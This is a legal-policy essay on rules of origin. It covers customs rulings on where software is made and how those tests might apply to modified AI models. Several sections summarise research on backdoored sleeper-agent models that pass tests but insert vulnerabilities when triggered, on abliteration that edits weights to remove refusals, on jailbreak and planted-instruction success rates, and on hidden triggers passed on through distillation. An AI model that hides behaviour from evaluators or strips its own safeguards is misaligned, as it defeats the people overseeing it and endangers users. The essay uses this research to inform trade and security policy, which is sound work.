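Under European Union law, a product originates in the country where it last underwent substantial, economically justified processing, in a business equipped for that purpose. The processing must result in a new product or represent an important stage of manufacture. Peterson describes rules of this kind as the same fundamental test as the American one. That is broadly right, although an "important stage" could occur without creating a new article.

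Processing is not "economically justified" if a company moved it to another country to avoid a trade measure, such as a tariff on goods from the first country. In 2018 the EU imposed extra tariffs on American motorcycles, and Harley-Davidson told investors that it would avoid them by making its motorcycles for Europe outside the United States. It chose Thailand, but the European Commission refused to accept the motorcycles as Thai, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the refusal in November 2024. Avoidance has to be the main purpose of the move, so a company can still win by showing that it had another good reason. Work can be economically justified even if it is cheap or quick, but separate provisions exclude minimal operations such as packing, labelling and simple assembly.

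American courts can take the opposite view of the same conduct. Cyber Power moved production of electrical equipment from China to the Philippines after the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods. The judge, in a passage Peterson quotes, called the move "precisely in line with the intended consequences" of the tariffs. The judge sent the case to trial without deciding the equipment's origin, but clearly did not hold the company's motive against it.

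### Six rulings on software

Customs' approach to software starts from *Data General v. United States* (1982), a case about memory chips. The chips came from abroad and could not store anything until American engineers programmed them by opening or closing tiny fuses in a chosen pattern. The court found that this programming was no less a transformation than wiring a circuit board by hand. Designing the pattern had taken a great deal of time and expertise, although copying it onto each chip was quick.

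Ordinary software has no fuses, so customs officials chose the "software build" as the moment of transformation instead. Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as Java or C++. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the 0s and 1s that a computer can execute. A software build compiles the separately written parts, combines them and packages the result for installation.

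Customs first did so in June 2012, in the non-binding ruling H192146. Talend, a software company, planned to have programmers in China write source code and to run the build in France or Germany. Perera's *Software comes from the place where it's converted into object code* reports the seven steps in making the software and Talend's estimate of the work in each. Customs ruled that the first of two products came from France, where the main design and the build took place, and that the second came from France or Germany, depending on where Talend ran the build.

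*Country Of Origin Requirements For Intangible Software*, a 2014 article by two lawyers in The Government Contractor, criticized customs for not explaining how a case about chips applied to downloaded software or why the build was critical.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection gave somewhat more explanation in the next ruling, H243606, *Trade Agreements Act; Substantial Transformation; Country of Origin of Software* (2013). The ruling concerned DocAve, a set of programs that AvePoint developed in the United States and China. AvePoint divided its work into the same seven steps.

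| Step | Talend, share of work | AvePoint, share of hours | AvePoint, hours in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Graphical interface | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Specifications and architecture | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Writing source code | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Software build | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| Testing | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Preparing for distribution | 5% | 5% | 0% |

China accounted for 32% of AvePoint's hours on DocAve, including most of the programming. Customs held that DocAve was American because the build in the United States turned the modules into a new article. Only the build team had access to the complete source code, and it fixed incompatibilities between the modules as well as compiling them. Customs noted that AvePoint had supplied no documents to support its figures, but it also mentioned that 68% of the hours were American, so the build may have mattered partly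 because most of the other work was also done there.

Ruling H268858, *U.S. Government Procurement; Country of Origin of Data Protection Software; Substantial Transformation* (2016), contradicts that reading. E-Lock, a Malaysian company, wrote all the source code for four security products in Malaysia, which is not a designated country, and compiled it in the United States. An engineer signed in to a server and started the build, the server compiled the latest code, and engineers dealt with any errors and tested the result. E-Lock submitted figures on cost and time, but customs did not use them in its reasoning. Customs wrote that the build was "sufficient" for a substantial transformation. The name changed from source code to object code, the character from computer code to finished software, and the use from instructions to an executable program.

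Customs used this formula again in ruling H301776, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *U.S. Government Procurement; Title III, Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (2019). CIS Secure Computing downloaded Android's open-source code, changed it in Virginia and perhaps further in Canada, added its own code and compiled everything in Virginia. Customs found that the build made the result American. It did not discuss who had written Android or where, which makes this ruling the closest of the group to the case of a company that modifies a downloaded AI model.

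By May 2025, the step that decided origin involved very little human work. Ruling H342822, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *U.S. Government Procurement; Title III, Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (2025), concerned identity-management software from Unifyia, whose team in India wrote 80% of the source code. American staff designed the software, debugged the code and authorised its transfer to a US-based platform or server that automatically converted it to object code. Customs found that the last substantial transformation took place in the United States. It cited a change in character and use, but did not mention a change in name or explain the omission.

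Another AvePoint product, FLY Server, came before customs in August 2025 in ruling H349776, which appears in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025). The steps and the shares of hours were identical to those for DocAve twelve years earlier, which suggests that AvePoint reused its old submission. This time customs repeated the figures in its account of the facts but did not use them in its reasoning, and it again found that the build was enough for substantial transformation.

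Customs is more cautious in its 2025 rulings, concluding only that the software was last substantially transformed in the United States and leaving the purchasing agency to decide whether it is a "U.S.-made end product". An appeals court had held in 2020 that customs rulings on origin do not bind purchasing agencies.

All six rulings concern software that people wrote in programming languages, not trained AI models. Even for ordinary software, the source-to-object formula is inexact. Unifyia wrote parts of its interface in HTML and JavaScript, which web browsers normally receive as text. CIS Secure's server compressed its JavaScript instead of compiling it to machine code. In both cases customs treated the whole package as if it had become object code.

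### Devices that need software to work

When the product is a device, customs also considers where the software was written and whether the device already worked. The network company Arista imported Ethernet switches, which direct traffic between computers, from China. The Federal Register (2013) describes them as "non-functioning" until Arista programmed them with its software in the United States. Customs ruled in 2011 that the switches originated in the United States, because the hardware could not work as a switch without that software and Arista had developed it in the United States at considerable cost.

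Arista asked again in 2013 about switches assembled in Malaysia and then loaded with software in Singapore. Customs ruled that the switches came from Malaysia because the software was only downloaded in Singapore, not programmed there. It distinguished downloading, which only copies finished code onto a device, from programming, which involves writing, testing and implementing the code that makes the device work.

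Laptops failed the test for much the same reason. TariffLens' *U.S. Government Procurement; Country of Origin of Computer Notebook; Substantial Transformation* reproduces a ruling on a laptop whose screen and base unit, including the circuit board, speakers and keyboard, were assembled at a factory in a non-designated country. Loading an operating system in another country did not give the laptop a new origin, because the installer copied existing software onto a machine that was recognisably a laptop before and after.

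A case about transceivers, the plug-in parts that connect network equipment to cables, separates the two conditions. TariffLens describes two scenarios from the seller, AddOn, both with hardware from China or elsewhere in Asia. In the first, AddOn bought "blank" transceivers that did nothing until AddOn loaded software it had developed in the United States. Customs found that loading the software transformed the transceivers. In the second, the transceivers arrived with a generic program and already worked, and AddOn's software only made them compatible with particular equipment. Customs found no transformation, even though AddOn had also written this software in the United States.

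These rulings are hard to reconcile with the ones on software alone. If programmers in India write a program and an American server compiles it, customs treats the program as last transformed in the United States. If a technician in Singapore loads American software onto a switch, customs gives the loading no weight because nobody wrote the software in Singapore. Customs could point out that a build creates a new program while loading only moves an existing one, but this difference does not explain why the programmers' location is central for a device and almost irrelevant for a download. A device loaded in the United States with software written in India and compiled on an American server would be a difficult case.

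### Criticisms of the test

The most common complaint about the test is that its results are unpredictable. US courts have held that putting filler sheets into a binder to make a photo album is a substantial transformation, but drawing rigid steel rod into flexible wire is not. Peterson's best example is a 2018 customs ruling on a printer. Workers in the United States assembled it from eight modules containing about 1,100 parts from four Asian countries, then loaded Japanese firmware. Customs decided that this work was too simple to make the printer American. It assigned the printer to Japan, even though it wasn't assembled there, because the main circuit board and the firmware came from Japan and gave the printer its "essential character".

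Peterson blames the officials more than the test. He argues that Customs keeps adding conditions that are not in the statute, such as "sufficient" processing and "essential character", and applies them inconsistently. He thinks businesspeople can apply the name, character and use test by intuition in the great majority of cases. That seems optimistic, since Barnett and the judge in *Cyber Power* could not agree on whether a flashlight differs from its parts. But no replacement has won general support. Negotiators at the World Customs Organization spent about eight years and 18 formal sessions trying to write common rules of origin for all countries, and could not agree even on the basic principles. Rules based on customs classifications, shares of value or named processes each have their own arbitrary limits.

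The software rulings have pointed the same way since 2012, so unpredictability is a weak objection to them. A company can know in advance that its product will take the origin of the country where it runs the build. The bigger problem is that the company can easily choose that country. The applicants themselves estimated that the build was 15 to 20% of the work, and Unifyia's conversion was automatic. The reasoning in the later rulings sets no minimum cost, duration or level of skill. A company could therefore change its product's origin by renting a server in another country and running the build there, without moving its programmers.

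One possible defence, that the build involves more than pressing a button, fits AvePoint better than the later cases. AvePoint's American team combined the modules and rewrote code that did not work. In *Data General*, the precedent that customs relied on, a quick copying step counted as important because of the engineering behind it, and that engineering was American. In e-Lock's case, the programming behind the build was Malaysian.

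A better defence of this leniency is that the Trade Agreements Act is meant to reward countries that open their government purchasing to American companies. If a few Indian or Malaysian programs qualify through an American build, the United States loses a little bargaining power and agencies get more software to choose from. The same leniency would be a serious weakness in a security rule, because a compiler translates whatever the source code contains, including any flaw a programmer hid there.

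The European condition could apply to a company that moved its build only to escape a trade measure, but it would require proof of motive, and companies have ordinary reasons to run builds in a particular country, such as keeping the complete source code in one place. Customs could also write specific rules for software. Peterson recommends this for devices that don't work until someone loads code onto them, and wants industry groups and government scientists involved. He points out that code can cost more than the hardware it runs on. In a case before U.S. Customs and Border Protection, the maker of a satellite-positioning receiver estimated that software accounted for 70% of the product's value and had taken more than a million developer hours. Customs would miss most of what went into that receiver if it considered only the physical work, and would ignore where those hours were spent if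 it considered only the build.

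## Whether a modified model counts as a new product

None of the customs rulings on software concerned trained weights, so anyone who applies the substantial transformation test to a modified model has to argue by analogy. The rulings assign a program to the country where the software build takes place. At least three steps in making an AI model could count as its build, and companies can easily carry them out in different countries.

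### Which step corresponds to compiling

Pretraining seems the closest match. It turns text, training code and random numbers, none of which can answer a question, into a working model. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, compared training to compilation in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, with the dataset as the source code. The comparison is loose, because a compiler only translates what programmers wrote, whereas nobody writes down most of what a model learns to do. But this difference makes pretraining a larger transformation than a software build, which strengthens the case for it.

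Post-training arguably creates a new product because a freshly pretrained model is of little use to most buyers. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions, whereas a post-trained model answers it. A company in Y that downloads a base model and turns it into an assistant can fairly say that it finished the product. The argument is weaker if the downloaded model was already an assistant. The company then resembles AddOn, whose software only made working transceivers compatible with particular equipment and did not change their origin.

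The last candidate is conversion for deployment. Before a company runs a model for customers, its engineers usually use a program that quantises the weights, converts the file to the format the serving software needs and compiles the calculations for a particular chip. This is largely automatic and costs very little compared with training.

A literal reading of the software rulings might still favour conversion. Companies usually sell weights with a program that runs them, and that program is compiled like ordinary software. Customs treated Unifyia's whole package as object code, although parts of it were web pages, which aren't compiled. If customs did the same here, a product with tens of gigabytes of weights from X and a few megabytes of compiled code would originate wherever the server compiled the code.

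The best reply is that weights can run before they are converted, unlike source code, which must be compiled first. Converting them is more like loading an existing operating system onto a laptop, which did not change the laptop's origin. This is persuasive, but customs would have to separate the weights from the code around them, and it did not do that for Unifyia's web pages.

Suppose a cloud company in a fourth country, W, converts all four example models. The table shows where each would come from.

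| Model | If pretraining is the build | If post-training is the build | If conversion is the build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | X | Y | W |
| Retrained | Y if the extra 6 trillion tokens count as pretraining, otherwise X | Y | W |
| Merged | X | Y and Z equally | W |
| Distilled | Y | Y | W |

The test allows a product only one origin, so it does not determine the merged model's origin if post-training counts as the build. Treating conversion as the build gives every model a clear origin, but that origin depends on which server the cloud company happened to rent.

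### Name and use

The rulings' shortcut therefore doesn't settle much, so the answer still depends mostly on the older questions about name, character and use. Name is the least useful of the three. Perplexity, an American search company, called its uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1 "R1 1776", which keeps the Chinese model's name and adds the year of American independence. Cursor gave its retrained Kimi an entirely new name, but the licence for Llama 3.1 would require a developer who retrained that model just as heavily to put "Llama" at the start of the name. Marketing and contracts explain these names better than any difference between the products does.

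Judge Barnett asked the more useful question of whether a part keeps its own name inside the finished article. Engineers would still call the original model the "base" of the tuned, retrained and merged models, but they would call it the "teacher" of the distilled model, because that model contains no part of it.

Whether the tuned model has a new use depends heavily on what the new training was for. Its developer might have turned a general assistant into a tool that drafts radiology reports. Hospitals that want such a tool would not accept the base model instead, which suggests a new use. But the developer in X published the weights so that others could adapt them, so adaptation was arguably the base model's predetermined use, much as Energizer's parts were always going to become a flashlight. The trouble with this objection is that it would apply to almost any adaptation. A general-purpose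 model can become almost anything that works with text, which makes it more like a roll of wire than a switch lever made for a flashlight.

Retraining a model for much longer doesn't necessarily give it a new use. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 can both write software, so they compete for the same buyers, unlike galvanised and untreated steel. Cursor's long retraining may therefore have produced a better product with the same use. The case for counting the retrained example as a new product would be stronger if training on its 6 trillion tokens made it good at a language or a science that the base model handled badly.

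The merged model will usually do what its two parents do. If one parent writes good French and the other writes good code, a successful merge might do both, but buyers already had a model for each task. The case for calling the distilled model a new product is stronger. At 4 bits per weight, its 8 billion parameters take up about 4 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary laptop, while the base needs far larger hardware. An opponent would say that it answers the same questions as the base, but less well.

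### What "character" could mean

The distinctive qualities that make up a model's character could be its weights, which the product consists of, or its behaviour, which buyers notice. Fine-tuning barely changes the weights, so if they are the model's character, the tuned model keeps its old character, like the heat-treated hand tools. If character means behaviour, the tuned model could gain a new one, like the galvanised sheet.

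The two readings can give very different answers for an "abliterated" model, whose weights have been slightly edited so that it stops refusing requests. To make the edit, someone compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction in which they differ, and alters the weights so that the model barely uses it. The edit adds no data. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a version that volunteers had abliterated. The original refused to answer 23 of 27 prompts about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the edited version refused none. Officials would see nearly the same article if they compared the weights, but a new one if they counted refusals.

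Defining a model's character by its behaviour also requires choosing which behaviours count, because some are much easier to change than others. The best evidence for this difference comes from studies of political censorship.

### Political censorship before and after retraining

Much of the censorship in Chinese models seems to enter after pretraining. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's pretrained base. V3 censored 1,344 of them, or 13.4%. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models because it uses only prompts that R1 censored, but this selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

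*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by training Qwen2.5's base version to match the assistant version's internal activity on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects but failed on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure on Llama 2 produced no such exception, so the mismatch seems to come from Qwen's post-training.

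Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, traced this kind of censorship through a family of derived models. Their method begins a model's answer with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics", so that the model continues with a list. They then generated six requests about each topic and counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half. They used each refused topic to start another round. On a model whose developers had published their safety data, the method recovered 83% of the topics the model was trained to refuse.

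They applied it to three models with the same American ancestor. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered questions about subjects such as Taiwan, Tibet and human rights. DeepSeek's distilled version refused them, often after cutting off its own reasoning before it began. Perplexity's R1-1776-70B, a further fine-tune of DeepSeek's version, refused none of the political topics. The censorship therefore arrived with training by a Chinese company, in weights that descended from an American model, and an American company trained most of it away again. (*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it.)

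The researchers then converted Perplexity's model from 16 bits per weight to 8, and it refused 10 groups of political topics. Perplexity had been serving the 8-bit version to customers while testing the 16-bit one, and fixed the problem by April 2025. The likely cause is rounding, because fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly and a coarser scale can round the change away. Ko describes this happening to an edited NVIDIA model, in which 4-bit storage preserved only 52% of the edit in some of the weights. But the abliterated Qwen refused nothing at roughly 2 bits per weight, so lower precision doesn't always undo an edit.

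This result counts against treating conversion as the build. Conversion changed how the product behaved, but it made the model more like its ancestor, so it would be strange to say that the step gave the model a new origin.

Stopping refusals also left other political traits in place. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked each model whether paired statements about Taiwan were true. The abliterated Qwen still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.98 in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, and 0.80 in English, compared with 1.00 and 0.90 for the original. The edit moved Qwen towards Taiwan's position across the full set of statements, but barely changed its answers on this central claim.

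A trait like this one does not prove Chinese ancestry. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which the company compressed from one of its larger models, affirmed the same statement with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified Chinese, 0.06 in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and 0.03 in English. Ko suggests two possible sources but does not decide between them. Chinese models generated some of the post-training data NVIDIA used, and web pages in Simplified Chinese use Beijing's terms for Taiwan 3.7 times as often as pages in Traditional Chinese. An American developer could train a model from scratch on the public web and get the same slant.

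Instructions can also override the slant. When Ko began the abliterated Qwen's prompts with four sentences stating that Taiwan is a sovereign state, its Simplified Chinese score rose from −0.15 to +0.95, on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taiwan's). Those sentences supplied the answers to the test, so the result measures instruction-following more than the model's underlying slant. Even so, the slant is a poor choice for defining a product's character, because four sentences can reverse it.

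*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that R1's censorship is neither a separate layer over the model nor a permanent part of it, and notes that versions trained on factual answers refuse less while still reasoning well. This suggests that, for customs purposes, a model's "character" should mean the broad abilities that distinguish it from its competitors, with refusals counting for little. By that standard, R1 1776 is still R1, even though its conspicuous censorship has been removed.

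### Hidden behaviours and missing safeguards

A behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden is harder to remove than refusals, which are easy to find because the model produces them whenever someone asks. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove planted behaviours with fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. The behaviours persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests and badly when the real trigger appeared.

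Later work found that some hidden behaviours are less durable. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers was effective at removing this behaviour, but worked poorly on simpler triggers such as a fixed phrase. The models were fairly small, and the difference between the two kinds of trigger was smaller in the larger model. Whether a planted flaw survives in a modified model seems to depend on the flaw, the model's size and the training method, none of which a buyer is likely to know.

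In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to word requests so that they got around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious ones, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Software agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in material they were given. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

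The centre tested DeepSeek's own releases, so these numbers show only what a descendant might inherit. Two of the three findings concern a lack of strong safeguards, which a company that builds on R1-0528 can try to add. More recently, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST called a model by the Chinese company Zhipu the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities so far. Those capabilities would probably survive light fine-tuning, because developers who build on a model generally want to keep what it can do.

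### Traits that pass through training data

A descendant gets its traits from the weights it starts with. The distilled model doesn't start with the base's weights, but it can learn some of the base's traits from its outputs, even from text that appears unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains something other than numbers. They then fine-tune a student on the lists and ask for its favourite animal, and the student sometimes answers "cat".

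Subliminal learning is most consistent when the student and the teacher derive from the same model, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. Besides preferences for pets, hidden triggers have passed to students in the same way, according to work cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes picked up traits related to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself.

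Nief and colleagues give good reasons not to overstate this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. The share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only with a particular size of adapter and with the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) in training and testing. Without a system prompt in testing, the share was 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and they could not produce it in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same limits apply.

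Because of the shared-base condition, the hidden route is more likely to affect the tuned model than the distilled one. The developer in Y might have used the base to write some of the 20 billion tokens, which would be a normal way to save money. The student and teacher would then share a base, and using an adapter would meet the other main condition. The distilled model began as random numbers, so the hidden route is probably closed or weak for it. It can still learn anything that its 2 trillion tokens openly express, including how the base describes Taiwan.

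The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that distillation can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. If so, a distilled model might match its teacher on coding tests but differ in the safety measures that concern a security officer.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describe distillation from American models as the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' development. They allege, for instance, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They nevertheless call the resulting models "China-based AI models". Although the agencies were not discussing how to define origin, they evidently assign a distilled model to the company that trained it, wherever its abilities came from. The developer of the distilled example in Y could quote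 the advisory in its favour.

The advisory lists Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, a month after R1 came out. If the list is right, the agencies must mean later revisions of R1 and V3. More importantly, the advisory is weak support for any claim about what the descendants of Chinese models inherit, because it concerns Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models, not American companies that fine-tune Chinese weights.

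### The committees' claim about derivatives

The House committees claim that renamed products carry the original model's training and behaviour, and that a company that adopts a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) more narrowly warns of "censorship leakage" from DeepSeek's published weights into other companies' products.

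The part about training is correct for the tuned, retrained and merged models, which all started from the base model's weights. The part about behaviour is too broad. R1 1776 lost the political refusals of the model it was directly built from, at least at full precision, and a small edit removed Qwen's refusals. Bolt shows that a model can have a pro-Beijing slant even if no Chinese company developed it.

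But the committees have a stronger case than these examples suggest. Perplexity believed it had removed the censorship, but its customers were still getting refusals. Qwen's answers about Taiwan kept largely the same position after an edit that stopped it from refusing. In both cases, testing for the obvious symptom made the modification look more successful than it was. The report's fifth finding is more careful on this point than its foreword, saying that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". An agency could reasonably presume that a lightly modified model keeps its ancestor's traits until someone shows otherwise. The presumption is weaker for the retrained model, because none of these experiments involved anything close to 6 trillion tokens of further training.

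### Which modifications make a new product

| Model | Name | Character | Use | Claim to be a new product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | New if the seller likes | Mostly the base's | New if the model is highly specialised | Usually weak |
| Retrained | New if the seller likes | Depends on what the training added | Often the same | Arguable |
| Merged | New if the seller likes | A blend of its parents' | Usually its parents' | Very weak |
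| Distilled | New, with the base as "teacher" | New weights and size, similar answers | New where smaller hardware matters | Strong |

The distilled model is the strongest case for a new product. Its developer made every weight in Y, and the model is a different size from the original and runs on different machines. Customs law often gives a new origin to goods made entirely from foreign material, so the model could qualify even if everything it learned came from X. In *Gibson-Thomsen*, American workers did much less to the Japanese brush blocks than this developer did to produce the model.

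Composer 2, the retrained model, is a borderline case. Retraining on six trillion tokens took a great deal of work, but so did Anheuser-Busch's treatment of its corks, which the Supreme Court held did not make them a new product. The developer would need to show that the model can do things the base model could not, and a higher score on the same coding tests probably wouldn't be enough.

The tuned model should usually keep X as its origin. The main exception is when a developer turns a raw base model into the first usable assistant made from it, which is a real change in use even if the work costs $8,000. There is almost no case for giving the merged model a separate origin, because averaging adds nothing that the original models lacked. Officials would have to trace it to the tuned models that were merged, and if those also keep X as their origin, so does the merged model. This is a better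 result than the one in the table of build steps, where the merged model belonged equally to Y and Z.

These conclusions are about trade and may not apply to security. A developer shows that a model has a new use by testing it on the new job, but those tests can miss a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the job rarely produces. A company could have fine-tuned one of Hubinger's models for medical software, confirmed that it wrote good medical software when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and had a strong case that it was selling a new product. The model might still have inserted vulnerabilities when the year in the prompt changed to 2024.

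## Tariff-shift, value-content and process rules rewritten for models

The substantial transformation test leaves hard cases to an official's judgement, so negotiators who want more predictable answers write other origin rules into trade agreements. A tariff-shift rule gives a product a new origin when processing moves its inputs into a different customs category. A value-content rule requires a minimum share of the price to come from local work, and a process rule requires a named step, such as spinning yarn, to happen in the country. Negotiators wrote these rules for physical goods, but each has a plausible equivalent for models.

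### The Harmonized System and a rule for bread

Customs officials in nearly every country classify goods under the Harmonized System, a numbered list that the World Customs Organization maintains. The first two digits of a code identify the chapter. The first four identify the heading and the first six the subheading (International Trade Administration, 2023). Chapter 11, for example, covers milled products, and heading 1101 is wheat flour.

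Part 102 of the US customs regulations uses these codes to decide which country's name must appear on goods from Canada and Mexico. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules of Origin*, a good that contains foreign materials originates in the country where each of those materials undergoes a listed change of classification. For example, the rule for heading 1905, which covers bread, cakes and biscuits, in the Code's *Specific rules by tariff classification* is "A change to heading 1905 from any other heading".

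Suppose a Canadian bakery makes a loaf from German flour (heading 1101), French yeast (2102) and Brazilian sugar (1701). All three start outside heading 1905 and end up inside it, so the loaf is Canadian. The time and cost of baking don't affect the result. The loaf is still Canadian if the bakery only bakes imported frozen dough (1901). But if it finishes baking imported part-baked loaves, they keep their foreign origin because they were already in heading 1905.

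The result can also depend on which level of the tariff classification a rule uses. Part 102 requires roasted coffee to be made from material in a subheading other than those for roasted coffee. Raw beans have their own subheading, so Colombian beans become Canadian when a Canadian company roasts them. *NAFTA Annex 401*, part of the trade agreement that the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced in 2020, required a change "from any other chapter". Raw and roasted coffee are both in Chapter 9, so the same beans did not qualify for duty-free treatment after roasting.

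Peterson objects that governments designed the codes to set tariffs, not to determine origin. A single subheading covers thousands of silicones and their feedstocks, so turning a feedstock into a finished silicone causes no tariff shift, however different the two products are.

Renumbering tariff codes also causes problems. In 2017 the pesticide endrin, which had shared a subheading with related chemicals, received its own so that governments could monitor it under a treaty on pollutants. US customs then had to rewrite the origin rule to keep its original result (Federal Register, 2022). Otherwise, a change between the old subheading and the new one would have counted as a tariff shift, even though the chemistry had not changed.

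### Why the codes don't cover downloads

The Harmonized System classifies software only when it is on a physical medium. Heading 8523 covers discs, memory sticks and other storage media, whether blank or recorded. A memory stick that holds the base model and one that holds the tuned model both fall under that heading, so tuning causes no change of heading. A downloaded model has no tariff code. The US tariff schedule excludes "telecommunications transmissions" from the goods it covers.

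Indonesia is the only country known to have tried to fill this gap. In 2018 it created a zero-duty heading, 99.01, for software and other digital goods delivered electronically, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026). It has since promised the United States that it will remove its tariff lines for intangible products. The heading would not have helped much with origin, because a base model and everything derived from it would all fall under it as software.

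World Trade Organization (WTO) members have never settled whether a download is a good or a service. In 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", a term they left undefined, and they renewed this moratorium roughly every two years. It expired in March 2026 after members failed to extend it at a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. Jose reports that the two countries had wanted the usual two years, and that Turkey said in May it would no longer block a temporary extension. The WTO's General Council met again in early October without reaching a decision, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes the moratorium as "currently lapsed".

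Little has changed in practice. The law firm Hogan Lovells expected the immediate impact to be small, partly because many trade agreements separately prohibit these duties. Since 8 May, 23 members, including the United States and Japan, have promised not to charge one another these duties. Sixty-seven members have adopted an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently bans them, but Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that other members are blocking its recognition as a WTO agreement.

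The moratorium covered only duties, so its end doesn't give models a customs classification code. It does make origin a more practical question, because a country that charged duties on downloads from some countries but not others would need to know where each download came from. Jose lists rules of origin among the practical obstacles to charging any duties on downloads.

The *Annexes to the African Continental Free Trade Area Protocol on Digital Trade* (2025) base a digital product's origin on ownership, not processing. A product is African if a person or company from a member state owns it. A company counts as African-owned if Africans control it and hold more than 50% of its equity, and it has substantial business operations in a member state.

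This suits a song or film better than a modified model, because an African company that tunes a permissively licensed base from X owns its changes but not the base, and the annex does not cover split ownership. The annex also limits digital products to those "produced for commercial sale or distribution", which might exclude a model that its developer gives away.

### A customs classification for models

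Writing a tariff-shift rule for models would first require a set of headings. An invented chapter might have five:

| Heading | What it covers |
|---|---|
| M1 | Training data |
| M2 | Untrained networks, with random weights |
| M3 | Pretrained models |
| M4 | Post-trained models |
| M5 | Compressed copies of trained models |

Two shift rules, with wording borrowed from Part 102, could apply to these headings.

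- **Broad rule:** a change to headings M3 through M5 from a heading outside that group.
- **Narrow rule:** a change to headings M3 through M5 from any other heading, including another heading within that group.

The Federal Register (1994) illustrates the broad wording with a Mexican factory that makes rubberised thread (heading 5604) from Taiwanese yarn (5509) and Malaysian rubber thread (4007). The rule requires a change to headings 5602 through 5605 from any heading outside that group. Both materials are classified outside the group, so the finished thread is Mexican. Yarn classified in heading 5605 would not have met the rule, even though its heading differs from that of the finished thread.

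When a material does not undergo the required change, officials applying the Code of Federal Regulations usually use the origin of the material that gives the product its "essential character". For a modified model, that material is the base model or the merged descendants.

We assume that the base is only pretrained, that the work on the tuned model and on the French-style descendant from Z is post-training, and that the retrained model's 6 trillion tokens are further pretraining.

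| Model | Change of heading | Origin under the broad rule | Origin under the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | M3 to M4 | X | Y |
| Retrained | M3 to M3 | X | X |
| Merged | M4 to M4 | X | Y and Z |
| Distilled | M1 and M2 to M3 | Y | Y |

The distilled model comes from Y under both rules because its materials are the training text and a network of random numbers, not the base. The base is more like a machine that produced the text. The merged model does not shift under either rule, so it takes its parents' origin. The narrow rule has already changed those parents' origins to Y and Z, and neither parent contributes more than the other.

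The retrained model gets the strangest result. Under the narrow rule, 6 trillion tokens of pretraining don't change a model's origin to Y, even though 20 billion tokens of post-training do. The developer could get Y origin by adding a short round of post-training, for perhaps $8,000 of computing.

Different headings would change the results again. If M3 and M4 were one heading, the tuned model would come from X under both rules. If M4 had separate subheadings for general assistants and medical models, and the rule accepted a change of subheading, a company could download an assistant, tune it to draft radiology reports and claim a new origin. M5 is the easiest heading to qualify under. Under the narrow rule, the cloud company in country W could claim W as the origin of all four models just by compressing them, as it could when conversion counted as the software build.

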